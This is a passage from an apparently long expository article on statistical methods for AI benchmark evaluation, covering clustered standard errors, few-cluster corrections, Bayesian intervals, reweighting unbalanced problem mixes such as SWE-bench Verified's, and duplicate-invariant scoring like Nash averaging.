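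Clustering usually matters less for the gap between two systems than for a single score, because a passage that is equally hard for both doesn't affect the gap. Only passages that suit one system better than the other do. Suppose each system's results on 2,500 questions, ten per passage, have a variance of 0.20. Of this, 0.05 comes from passages that are hard or easy for both systems, 0.01 from passages that are unusually hard or easy for that system alone, and 0.14 from individual questions. The intra-cluster correlation of each system's scores is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. Taking the difference between the systems removes the shared 0.05 and doubles the other two components, so the intra-cluster correlation of the differences is 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07.

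| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpaired | 1.3 |
| Clustered, unpaired | 2.4 |
| Ordinary, paired | 1.1 |
| Clustered, paired | 1.4 |

The paired, clustered figure is the right one here. An evaluator who corrected each system's error bar for clustering and then combined the two would get 2.4 points and might dismiss a real difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, warns against this mistake. With 20 results per prompt and a correlation of 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, which reduced 2,400 results to an effective 407. That correction suits comparisons between different sets of prompts. But every model in the study answered the same prompts, which made comparisons between models more precise. Widening the error bars on those comparisons by the design effect would therefore have changed them in the wrong direction.

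The cluster bootstrap can do all this without the formulas. For DROP, an evaluator would draw 588 passages at random with replacement, keep all the questions about each, and recalculate the gap between the systems. After thousands of repeats, the spread of the gaps estimates the standard error. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this.

### When clusters are few

The reliability of a clustered standard error depends on how well the variation between clusters can be estimated, and adding questions to the same clusters does little to help. The 2000 planning contest that Howe and Dahlman drew on supplied 892 problems from only five domains, so an evaluator who clusters those results by domain has to estimate the variation between domains from five clusters.

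With only a few clusters, the error bars are too narrow for two reasons. First, Miller's formula measures the spread of the clusters around the sample's own average, which is closer to them than the true average is. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance is therefore, on average, only (G − 1)/G of the true variance. Second, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is correct only when the standard error is known precisely. With five clusters, the appropriate multiplier is 2.78, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

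Correcting both errors widens the interval by 58% for five clusters, about 10% for 20, and less than 1% for MGSM's 250. Without the corrections, a "95%" interval from five clusters would contain the true value only about 85% of the time, even if the clusters were equal in size and their averages followed a normal distribution.

The warning about few clusters comes from econometrics. A standard survey, Cameron and Miller's *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (2015), recommends clustered standard errors if the number of clusters is large. This is Douglas Miller, not the Miller who wrote about benchmarks. Researchers often treat 50 clusters as enough, but MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb's *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) rejects any such threshold. It reports that the usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable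 ones.

The reliability of clustered error bars depends largely on how similar the clusters are, especially in size. In one simulation that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, a single cluster held half of the observations. The false positive rate should have been 5% but was nearly 50%, even with 201 clusters. A benchmark dominated by one type of problem could have the same trouble.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The jackknife recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and estimates uncertainty from the spread of the results. The wild cluster bootstrap creates artificial data sets in which there is no true difference, typically by randomly flipping the signs of whole clusters' deviations, and checks how often they produce a result as extreme as the real one. With five clusters there are only 32 ways to flip the signs, so having few clusters limits this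 method too.

The evaluator also has to choose what counts as a cluster. If passages come from books and a system does worse on some books than others, clustering by passage makes the error bar too narrow. Clustering by book fixes this but may leave too few clusters to estimate the error reliably. A cautious evaluator can compute the standard error at each level and report the largest, but this risks missing real differences.

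### A Bayesian alternative

Ordinary and clustered intervals both rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. For each experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies and simulated 200 tests per accuracy at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, for a total of 80,000 tests.

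Even with 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In the experiment with clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval was reliable on small tests. Of the methods compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

That model has an overall accuracy θ and a number d that controls how closely the clusters' accuracies gather around θ. The intra-cluster correlation is 1/(1 + d). The program draws many candidate pairs of θ and d, and weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of correct answers in every cluster. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ. When a system answers every question correctly, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, but this method still gives a sensible range.

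The comparison favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model they fitted. The model assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that clusters are independent, and that answers are equally correlated within every cluster. When the true accuracies followed a different distribution from the one assumed, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones.

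The simulated clustering was also strong. The distribution chosen for d gives a correlation above 0.5 in about 63% of simulated tests and below MGSM's 0.28 in only about 8%. Standard intervals may therefore do better on real tests with weaker clustering. The comparison did not include the jackknife or the wild cluster bootstrap, so it does not show that a Bayesian model is the only good option.

### Repeated answers to one question

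Evaluators often run a system several times on each question to reduce noise. The answers to each question form a cluster, and their correlation depends on how much the system's chance of success varies between questions. In one of Miller's examples, that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6, so the correlation r is (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3.

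By the 1/r rule, unlimited answers to one question give only as much information as one answer to each of three different questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. Counting every answer as a separate question would make the error bar too narrow.

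Repeated ratings by an AI judge can add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between ten ratings of the same item on the benchmark VerifyBench, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings were as informative as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Treating all ten as independent would typically make the standard error too small by a factor of 2.8.

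Repeated runs are more informative if the evaluator only wants to know how a system does on this particular set of questions. Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified provide a lot of information about how scores on its 500 tasks vary from run to run. They can't show how the same agents would do on tasks outside the benchmark, because repeating the runs adds no new tasks.

### Models that share an ancestor

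Systems can also form clusters, but this is no problem when comparing two particular models. If B is a further-trained version of A, the two will often succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes the paired standard error smaller.

Shared ancestry matters when someone uses a sample of models to draw a conclusion about models in general. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models using 56 base models from families such as Pythia and Llama 2, whose members share much of their design and training data. If 56 models formed 14 families of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect would be 2.5 and the models would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones.

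That would also create the problem of having too few clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval* that a ranking of models has to treat each model as a cluster, and that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Models from the same family would reduce the effective number of clusters further.

Linguists have the same difficulty when they compare languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains why giving each language family its own term in a regression is only a partial solution. Such a term treats Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and Greek, because all three are in one family. A label such as "Llama" would likewise treat two lightly modified copies of one model as no closer to each other than two separate generations. Linguists can use a full family tree instead. Because the true tree is uncertain,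 *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) repeats its analysis over 1,000 likely trees.

A family tree may not fully describe how AI models are related, because a model can start from one family's weights and then train on another family's outputs, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill did. Developers also often don't publish what they trained on. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with one model from each family. If the result depends on which models are chosen, the full sample was less informative than it looked.

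### When to correct for clustering

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the decision to cluster standard errors depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatments. In their view, neither correlation within clusters nor the fact that clustered standard errors are larger is enough to justify the correction.

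In the 2017 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled about 1% of the whole population at random. Ordinary standard errors averaged 0.007, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. Clustered standard errors averaged 0.051, about seven times as large, and their intervals contained it every time. But if the 100 clusters had themselves been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been correct.

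Whether a benchmark's error bars need correcting depends on how its makers chose the questions. If they drew questions at random from a bank that covers every topic of interest, error bars for performance on that bank need no clustering by topic. If they picked some passages out of many and wrote ten questions on each, the error bars should allow for the passages they didn't pick. The data look the same in both cases, so no calculation on the results can show whether the correction is needed.

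Some tests fall between these cases. When a sample contains a large share of all the clusters of interest, the usual correction is too big. Abadie and colleagues estimated the link between college attendance and earnings from US census data that covered every state. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012 and the one clustered by state was 0.0269. Their method, which accounts for this complete coverage, gave 0.0035.

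The right error bar for a benchmark can therefore differ between readers. A company that uses exactly the 118 maintenance rules in DiagnosticIQ need not allow for unseen rules, but a company with other equipment should. MGSM's 250 problems are a sample of school mathematics, so most readers should cluster by problem. Someone who wants to generalise to other languages should also allow for correlation between questions in the same language. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering, which adds the variances from clustering by problem and by language, then subtracts the part counted twice. But MGSM has only ten languages, so the problem of having few clusters applies here too.

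Error bars should account for clustering when the property being compared belongs to whole clusters. Models in the same family often come out at about the same time, so a comparison of newer and older models should treat the family as the unit, even if an evaluator picked the individual models at random.

None of these methods changes the average. MGSM's score is the same whether its interval is ±1.7 or ±3.2 points. MacKinnon and colleagues note that large clusters carry more weight than small ones even when observations within each cluster are perfectly correlated, so the average can still reflect a different mix of problems from the target.

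## Over-represented problem types and shifted scores

When a test has too many problems of one type, the error in comparing two systems depends on how far the test's mix of types is from the target mix and how much one system's lead over the other varies between types.

### How far the wrong mix moves a comparison

Suppose that type k makes up a share w_k of the test and a share v_k of the target mix, and that system A leads system B on it by d_k points. A's overall lead is Σ w_k · d_k on the test and Σ v_k · d_k on the target mix. Subtracting one from the other gives the error in the published gap:

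error = Σ (w_k − v_k) · d_k, summed over the types k

For example, a test with two types of problem could be 70% type X, when type X makes up only 30% of the problems people meet in actual use.

| | Type X | Type Y | Test (70% X) | Use (30% X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 71% | 59% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| A's lead | +15 | −15 | +6 | −6 |

The error is (0.7 − 0.3) × 15 + (0.3 − 0.7) × (−15) = 12 points, enough to turn a 6-point deficit into a 6-point lead. The two systems tie when exactly half of the problems are of type X.

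Suppose a system C, which scores 74% on X and 44% on Y, takes B's place. The overall test scores are still 71% and 65%, but A now leads by 6 points on both types. When the lead is the same number d on every type, the error is d · (Σ w_k − Σ v_k), which is zero because each set of shares adds up to 1. In use, A scores 59% and C scores 53%, so the imbalance raises both test scores by 12 points without changing the gap between them. Because B and C have the same overall test score, the overall scores alone can't show whether the imbalance has distorted the comparison.

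There is also a limit to how large the error can be:

|error| ≤ S · (largest d_k − smallest d_k), where S = ½ Σ |w_k − v_k|

S is the share of the test that would have to change type to match the target mix. In the example with B, S is 0.4 and the leads differ by 30 points, so the error of 12 points is the largest possible (0.4 × 30). If A leads on every type, no mix of those types can put B ahead. But if A trails on some types and its overall lead is narrow, a small change in the mix can cancel that lead. For example, if A leads by 1 point overall and its leads on the various types run from −5 to +7, moving one twelfth of the weight from A's best type to its worst cancels the lead.

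### The make-up of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. The five largest repositories supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest supply about 8%.

One way to express this imbalance is the effective number of equal-sized repositories:

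effective number = n² / Σ n_k² = 1 / Σ w_k²

where n_k is the number of tasks from repository k and n is the total. Twelve equal repositories would give 12. Brand and Denain publish rounded shares, not exact counts, but these are enough for an estimate. If Django's share is 48%, its square alone is 0.23, so the effective number can't exceed about 4.3. Spreading the other tasks as evenly as the published shares allow gives about 3.8, and any less even spread gives a lower figure. The benchmark is therefore about as concentrated as one with three or four equal repositories. This doesn't mean that it contains only four independent tasks, since two Django bugs can have little in common.

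The concentration affects a ranking only if one system's lead over another differs between repositories. Suppose that A leads B by 4 points on Django and trails by 3 on everything else. Django makes up 48% of the tasks, so A is ahead overall by 0.48 × 4 − 0.52 × 3 = 0.36 points, about the size of the two-task gap between Huang's two leading entries. If each repository counted equally, A would trail by 2.4 points. Stanford's AIMS lab lists released results for 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks, so anyone can check real pairs of systems for such differences.

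The tasks are also unbalanced by type and length. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of them as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisation of existing code. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour and that only three would take more than four hours. A score that balanced the repositories but kept this mix of task lengths would be of little use to a company that wants help with week-long projects.

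### Rankings on broader sets of repositories

Several newer benchmarks apply the same kind of task to more repositories. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, built two of them with a program that installs old versions of software automatically. SWEE-Bench draws on 366 repositories, most of them less popular than those in SWE-bench. SWA-Bench draws on 44 applications, whereas SWE-bench contains only libraries, which are collections of code for other programs to use. They ran three models in the same scaffold on 535 tasks from each benchmark:

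| Model | SWE-bench | SWEE-Bench | SWA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 15.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 12.9% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

GPT-4o leads Haiku by 3 points on SWE-bench but trails it by 0.6 on the applications in SWA-Bench. That deficit is about three tasks, so it could easily be noise. The change may also come partly from exposure to the tasks during training. On SWA-Bench, GPT-4o solved 12.2% of the tasks that date from before its training data ended and 7.2% of the later ones. Haiku's rate fell less, from 11.0% to 9.1%, though only 44 tasks came after its training data ended.

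*SWE-bench Goes Live!*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), introduced SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. The largest repository supplies 136 tasks, or about 10%, and the effective number of repositories, calculated from the published counts, is 27. The leading combination of scaffold and model was OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also led on SWE-bench Verified at the time. Its success rate was 19.25%, compared with 43.20% on SWE-bench Verified in the same set-up.

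The choice of repositories explains little of this fall. SWE-bench-Live includes 216 tasks from eight of the original SWE-bench repositories, and OpenHands with Claude solved 22.96% of them, compared with 18.89% of the rest. Even using only the familiar repositories would recover just 4 of the 24 points, which is within the noise for 216 tasks. Django isn't one of the eight, so these results don't measure how much familiarity with Django helps.

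The size of the required fix is a more likely explanation. On SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands with Claude solved 48% of the tasks whose reference solution changed fewer than five lines in a single file, but under 10% of those whose solution changed more than 100 lines. Reference solutions on SWE-bench-Live change about 103 lines on average, while on SWE-bench Verified even the tasks that annotators expected to take one to four hours average only 50. Repository may not be the grouping that affects scores most, even though it is the most visible.

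### What happens when the tasks change

An early demonstration used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that researchers once treated as a standard test. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked more than 55 models using their scores on different selections of these tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three models.

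Dropping half of the tasks is a large change, equivalent to S = 0.5 in the formula above. Many of the models were also variants of one basic design, with small changes such as a different way of rescaling numbers between layers. We would expect such similar models to have close scores, and noise can change the order of close scores, as can the choice of tasks. The six winners are therefore stronger evidence of close scores at the top of the ranking than of a distinctive strength in any of the models.

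Optimisation algorithms search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. *SELECTOR* (Cenikj, Lang and colleagues, 2022) compared three of them, RSPSO, DE and CMA-ES, on 222 problems from five published suites, and found that standard tests gave directly contradictory results. The study also sorted the problems into 21 clusters by the shape of the function.

| Suite | Problems | Clusters covered | Result |
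|---|---|---|---|
| BBOB | 120 | 19 | RSPSO significantly better than both others |
| CEC 2013 | 28 | 6 | No significant differences |
| CEC 2014 | 30 | 4 | No significant differences |
| CEC 2015 | 15 | 3 | DE significantly better than both others |
| CEC 2017 | 29 | 2 | RSPSO significantly better than both others |

A researcher who wanted to promote DE could report only the CEC 2015 results. The two suites without significant differences are weaker evidence that the benchmarks conflict, because a test on about 30 problems can miss a difference that shows up on 120. But RSPSO does significantly better than DE on BBOB and significantly worse on CEC 2015, and having too few problems can't explain that reversal.

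RSPSO wins when all 222 problems are pooled, but the pool is badly unbalanced. The first attempt at clustering put 190 problems into one of 12 clusters and only one problem into each of six others. By the measure used for SWE-bench Verified, these 12 clusters are equivalent to about 1.4 clusters of equal size.

### Evidence that rankings mostly hold

Changing the tasks often makes much less difference than this. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, rebuilt 12 algorithms that make predictions from hospital records and tested them on two datasets. For each dataset, they used ten tasks with a clear clinical purpose, such as predicting whether a patient will die, and ten random ones. In a random task, the algorithm predicts whether an arbitrary code, such as one for a drug or a laboratory test, will appear in a patient's record within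 an arbitrary period.

This gave four settings, each with its own ranking. Between any two settings, 76% to 92% of pairs of algorithms kept the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The 12 algorithms form 66 pairs, so between 5 and 16 pairs switched order. The same algorithm came first in all four settings and the same three came last, while those in the middle changed rank more. The ranking on ten randomly generated tasks was almost the same as the ranking on the carefully designed clinical tasks.

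These figures describe averages over ten tasks. On individual clinical tasks, 15.2% of pairwise comparisons of algorithms in one dataset and 16.7% in the other went against the overall order. For random tasks, the figures were 8.3% and 10.9%. In the shift formula, d_k varies more between clinical tasks than between random ones, so the choice of clinical tasks matters more.

Pollet and McDermott also found a possible reason for some of this variation. One algorithm, MOTOR, first learns to estimate the time until various events, while another, MEDS-EIC-AR, first learns to predict the next event. On one dataset, MOTOR's performance relative to MEDS-EIC-AR improved as the prediction period grew longer, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The other dataset showed a similar trend, but it was not significant. If the pattern is real, a test with mostly long prediction periods would favour MOTOR, whatever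 the medical subject of its questions.

Language-model benchmarks agree to a similar extent. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. If scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that about 77% of pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks. This share drops only from about 80% for benchmarks of the same kind to 75% for benchmarks of different kinds.

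Epoch AI points out two weaknesses in these figures. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, and many pairs cover models released years apart. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so agreement across those years is little evidence that two benchmarks would agree on models released in the same month.

Both studies are compatible with the reversals found elsewhere. If one system leads another by 10 points on some problem types and 30 on others, it ranks higher under any mix of those types. Broad comparisons contain many such pairs. But buyers usually choose among a few top systems, whose leads are small and sometimes reverse, as they did for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 between Epoch AI's overall index and its software-engineering benchmarks. A high average correlation is therefore good evidence that a benchmark separates strong models from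 weak ones, but it doesn't show much about which of the top models is best.

### Finding the types

To correct the mix of problems, an evaluator first has to sort them by type. Existing labels, such as repository or school subject, are the easiest to use. Without labels, the evaluator can group problems by measured features, by their text, or by which systems solve them.

Cenikj and colleagues grouped functions by their features. They described each function with 63 numbers, such as how scattered its low points are, then measured the similarity of every pair and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which is high when functions are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Testing a new algorithm can't change these clusters, because they don't depend on the algorithms under test. But the chosen features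 may have little to do with what makes a function hard for a particular algorithm.

A language model can convert each written question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program can group the questions whose embeddings are close. The program can instead group questions by response pattern, the record of which systems got each question right. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each.

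The researchers first checked whether the response patterns contained real structure. They shuffled each model's results among the questions, which keeps the model's average the same but destroys any link between questions. On three of the benchmarks, the real patterns formed much clearer clusters than the shuffled ones, with silhouette scores of 0.52 to 0.61 compared with 0.21 to 0.29. On the fourth, a summarisation benchmark called CNN/Daily Mail, the real patterns scored only 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the shuffled ones.

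The two ways of grouping often disagreed. Similar text clearly went with similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail, where articles about the economy, for example, tended to produce similar scores. On ANLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, questions with similar text didn't have similar results. But ANLI also includes people's explanations of why a model failed on each question, and questions with similar explanations did have similar results. Some people wrote that the model couldn't do arithmetic. That weakness could cause failures on both a question about a football match and one about a company's accounts, which grouping by text would separate.

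Clustering questions by response pattern can mislead. Questions that every system answers correctly have identical patterns regardless of topic, so some clusters may reflect difficulty more than skill. The clusters also depend on which systems took the test, so adding a system can change them.

When Ailem and colleagues reweighted questions based on these clusters, some models moved as many as five places. One of their schemes kept only the most central question in each cluster, which makes the test much smaller, so noise may account for some of the movement.

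They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights for the individual questions. The top two models on ANLI changed places in about half of them, while rankings on CNN/Daily Mail almost never changed. Giving every question its own random weight is the same calculation as the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard method for estimating sampling noise. The ANLI result therefore shows that the top two models are close to a tie, and it isn't strong evidence that the mix of questions matters. To learn whether the mix matters, an evaluator has to raise or lower the weight of whole question types together.

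### Sampling and weighting

An evaluator who knows each problem's type decides separately how many problems of each type to run and how much weight to give each type's score. The number of problems determines how precisely the test measures performance on that type, and the weights determine which mix of types the final score describes.

Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with a bank of about 300 exercises in five clusters of 60, 20, 70, 110 and 30. The evaluator can afford to run only 50. A simple random sample would contain about three from the smallest cluster, too few to say much about it. Instead, the evaluator takes ten from each cluster and then multiplies each cluster's average by the cluster's size. Suppose that a system scores 90%, 50%, 70%, 40% and 80% on the five samples. The plain average is 66%, but the reweighted score is

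(60 × 90 + 20 × 50 + 70 × 70 + 110 × 40 + 30 × 80) / 290 = 62.4%

The plain average is too high as an estimate for the whole bank because the system does worst on the largest cluster, and equal sampling gave that cluster only a fifth of the weight. Cluster sizes are the right weights only if the bank has the target mix. If it doesn't, the evaluator can weight each cluster's average by its target share v_k instead, without running any system again. This is the same calculation as stratifying logged requests by difficulty, and it removes the error in the shift formula if the problems of each type in the test are like those of the same type in use. If they aren't, some error remains. For example, giving Django its proper weight doesn't correct for a company's Django bugs being much larger than those in the benchmark.

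When the target mix is unknown, people often average by type, which gives each type the same weight. This stops a large type from dominating, but makes the result depend on how the problems are divided into types. In the example with A and B, equal weights for X and Y produce a tie. If Y is split into two subtypes and A trails by the same 15 points on each, X gets only a third of the weight and A trails by 5 points overall. Splitting X in the same way instead puts A ahead by 5.

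Cenikj and colleagues faced the same choice with their 190 similar problems, which made up 86% of the pool. As one cluster out of 12, those problems would have had 8% of the weight. The researchers divided them into ten smaller clusters, for a total of 21, and took the most central problem from each. Ten of the 21 selected problems, or 48%, therefore came from the 190. On this reduced test, RSPSO was significantly better than CMA-ES but no longer significantly better than DE. Dividing the whole pool into 26 clusters, which gave the 190 problems 58% of the weight, led to the same conclusions.

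The conclusions also barely changed when the researchers drew other problems from near the centres of the larger clusters. In 15 repeats, the test separated RSPSO from CMA-ES every time and never separated RSPSO from DE. This consistency is useful because it means nobody could get a different winner by picking a convenient suite, but it doesn't show that the result is right for any particular user. A test with 21 problems will also miss many real differences, and it can miss the same ones in every repeat.

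Reweighting makes scores noisier when it relies heavily on a few problems. If SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories were weighted equally, the five smallest, with only about 40 tasks in total, would make up 42% of the score. For a system that solves 72% of tasks in every repository, the standard error would rise from 2.0 points to at least 3.3. The effect is more extreme for task length. If a company gave a fifth of the weight to tasks that take more than four hours, each of the three such tasks would count for almost 7 percentage points. Partial pooling can reduce this noise but brings back some of the bias. Writing more tasks is the better solution for a type that matters.

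### Finding gaps in a test

Reweighting can't correct for a problem type that is missing from the test. For instance, SWE-bench Verified only has tasks in Python, so its results can't be reweighted for a company that writes in Java.

Instance space analysis is a method for finding such gaps. An analyst measures features of each problem and uses them to place the problems on a two-dimensional map, with similar problems close together. Colouring the map by each system's results shows the regions where one system does better than the others. Empty regions show which kinds of problem the test lacks, if such problems can exist. Test makers can then try to write or generate some.

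*SELECTOR* groups the problems from five suites into 21 clusters. The CEC 2017 suite has 29 problems but covers only two of the clusters, so a win on it gives no direct evidence about the other 19. BBOB leaves out only two clusters, both of which appear in other suites. An analyst can find kinds of problems missing from all five suites only by looking for empty space between and beyond the clusters.

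Cenikj and colleagues write that researchers also use instance space analysis to select problems that maximise the differences between algorithms. Such a selection is good for learning what each algorithm does well, but average scores on it exaggerate those differences and don't represent performance on any natural mix of problems. The map depends on which features researchers choose. If they don't measure task length, a benchmark with no long tasks could appear to have no gaps.

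### Groups that nobody has labelled

Groups that nobody has thought to separate are the hardest to correct for. Researchers had previously found that when models move to a new setting, such as a different hospital, those with higher accuracy in the old setting usually have higher accuracy in the new one too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of test items on which this ranking is reversed.

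For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on images from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all the test images, the models' accuracy on the original collections and their accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. But on a selection of 55,000 of those images (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on the selected images.

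A system can trail on most of the images and still lead overall if its advantage on the rest is large enough. For example, if A trails B by 1 point on 77% of the images and leads by 10 points on the other 23%, the shift formula puts its overall lead at −0.77 + 2.3, or about 1.5 points.

The method, called OODSelect, finds these images without group labels. It starts with a table of which models classified which images correctly. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to include it, then adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation as low as possible. A penalty keeps the selection close to a chosen size.

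A search over so many images might find a reversal by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the selection on models that were not used to choose it. They also tried two simpler selections of the same sizes. Random selections kept the strong positive correlation, while the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation close to zero, so the reversed group is not just a collection of hard or mislabelled images.

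The largest group with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3 or lower) made up about half of a set of online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and 6% of a set of sketches. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation alone supports only the weaker claim that better models tend to do worse on the group.

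It is also unclear how often these groups occur in practice. OODSelect picks images one at a time to produce the reversal, and no hospital receives patients selected that way. The result matters more if the selected images share a feature that also identifies new patients. There is some sign that they do, because models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one category of pleural condition made up 68% of the selected group and 61% of all the images, a difference too small for that label alone to identify the group.

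A hospital that suspects a problem with pleural conditions can score those patients separately and weight their results properly, but it can't do this for the rest of the reversed group until someone works out what else those images have in common.

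## Scoring rules that ignore duplicates

To reweight a test, someone has to sort its problems into types and decide how much each type should count. Some researchers have looked for scoring rules that cancel the effect of duplicates automatically. With such a rule, an evaluator could add every available problem without checking whether it duplicates an existing one.

These rules are meant to achieve clone invariance, which *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines for exact copies of instances and systems. Every system gets the same result on a copied instance as on the original, and adding the copy must leave every system's rating unchanged. A copied system gets the same results as the original system, so it must receive the same rating, and adding it must leave all existing ratings unchanged.

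### What copies do to ordinary ratings

An example from Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, shows how one extra task can reverse a ranking:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of first three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 87.5 |

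Copying a system doesn't affect the other systems' average scores on a fixed set of tasks, but it can affect ratings based on contests between systems, such as Elo ratings. Elo ratings use the same kind of formula as the Bradley–Terry scores on Arena's leaderboard. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. All three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C puts B more than 100 points ahead of A, because B gains an opponent it usually beats and A gains one it usually loses to.

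If a single strength for each system explained all the win rates exactly, extra copies would not change the gaps between ratings, but real results seldom fit so well. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example without a cycle, in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time.

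### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a game. One player picks a system and the other picks a task. The first wants the system to score high on that task, and the second wants it to score low. Both can choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The task player's equilibrium probabilities become the task weights, and a system's rating is its weighted average score.

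For example, take two systems and two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Plain average | Plain average with three copies of task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A leads on the original test, but B leads when task 2 appears three times. In the game, if the task player gives task 1 a weight of w, the systems score

A: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

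B: 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

Increasing w raises A's score and lowers B's. The other player can pick whichever system scores higher, so the task player does best by making the two scores equal. Solving 0.4 + 0.5w = 0.7 − 0.2w gives w = 3/7. Task 2 gets the remaining weight of 4/7, and both systems score about 0.614.

Adding copies of task 2 gives the task player no new way to lower the score, so the copies together still get a weight of 4/7. The task player could split that weight between the copies in many ways without affecting the ratings. Nash averaging uses the most even equilibrium, the one with the highest entropy, so three copies get 4/21 each.

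The drawback of this invariance is that the game scores A and B equally, while each plain average ranks one above the other, though the two averages disagree about which. A and B tie whenever the player sometimes picks A and sometimes picks B, because the player must then expect the same score from both. The method can still produce a clear winner. If A had scored 0.8 on task 2, it would have been better than B on both tasks. The task player would then have put all the weight on task 2, A's weaker task, and A would have won by 0.8 to 0.7.

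Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results on 54 Atari games for 20 players, including programs and a human baseline. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They suggested that programs had seemed better than people because the benchmark contained too many games that suit programs. That may be true, but the method readily produces ties between players with different strengths, so the tie is weak evidence that people and programs were equally good.

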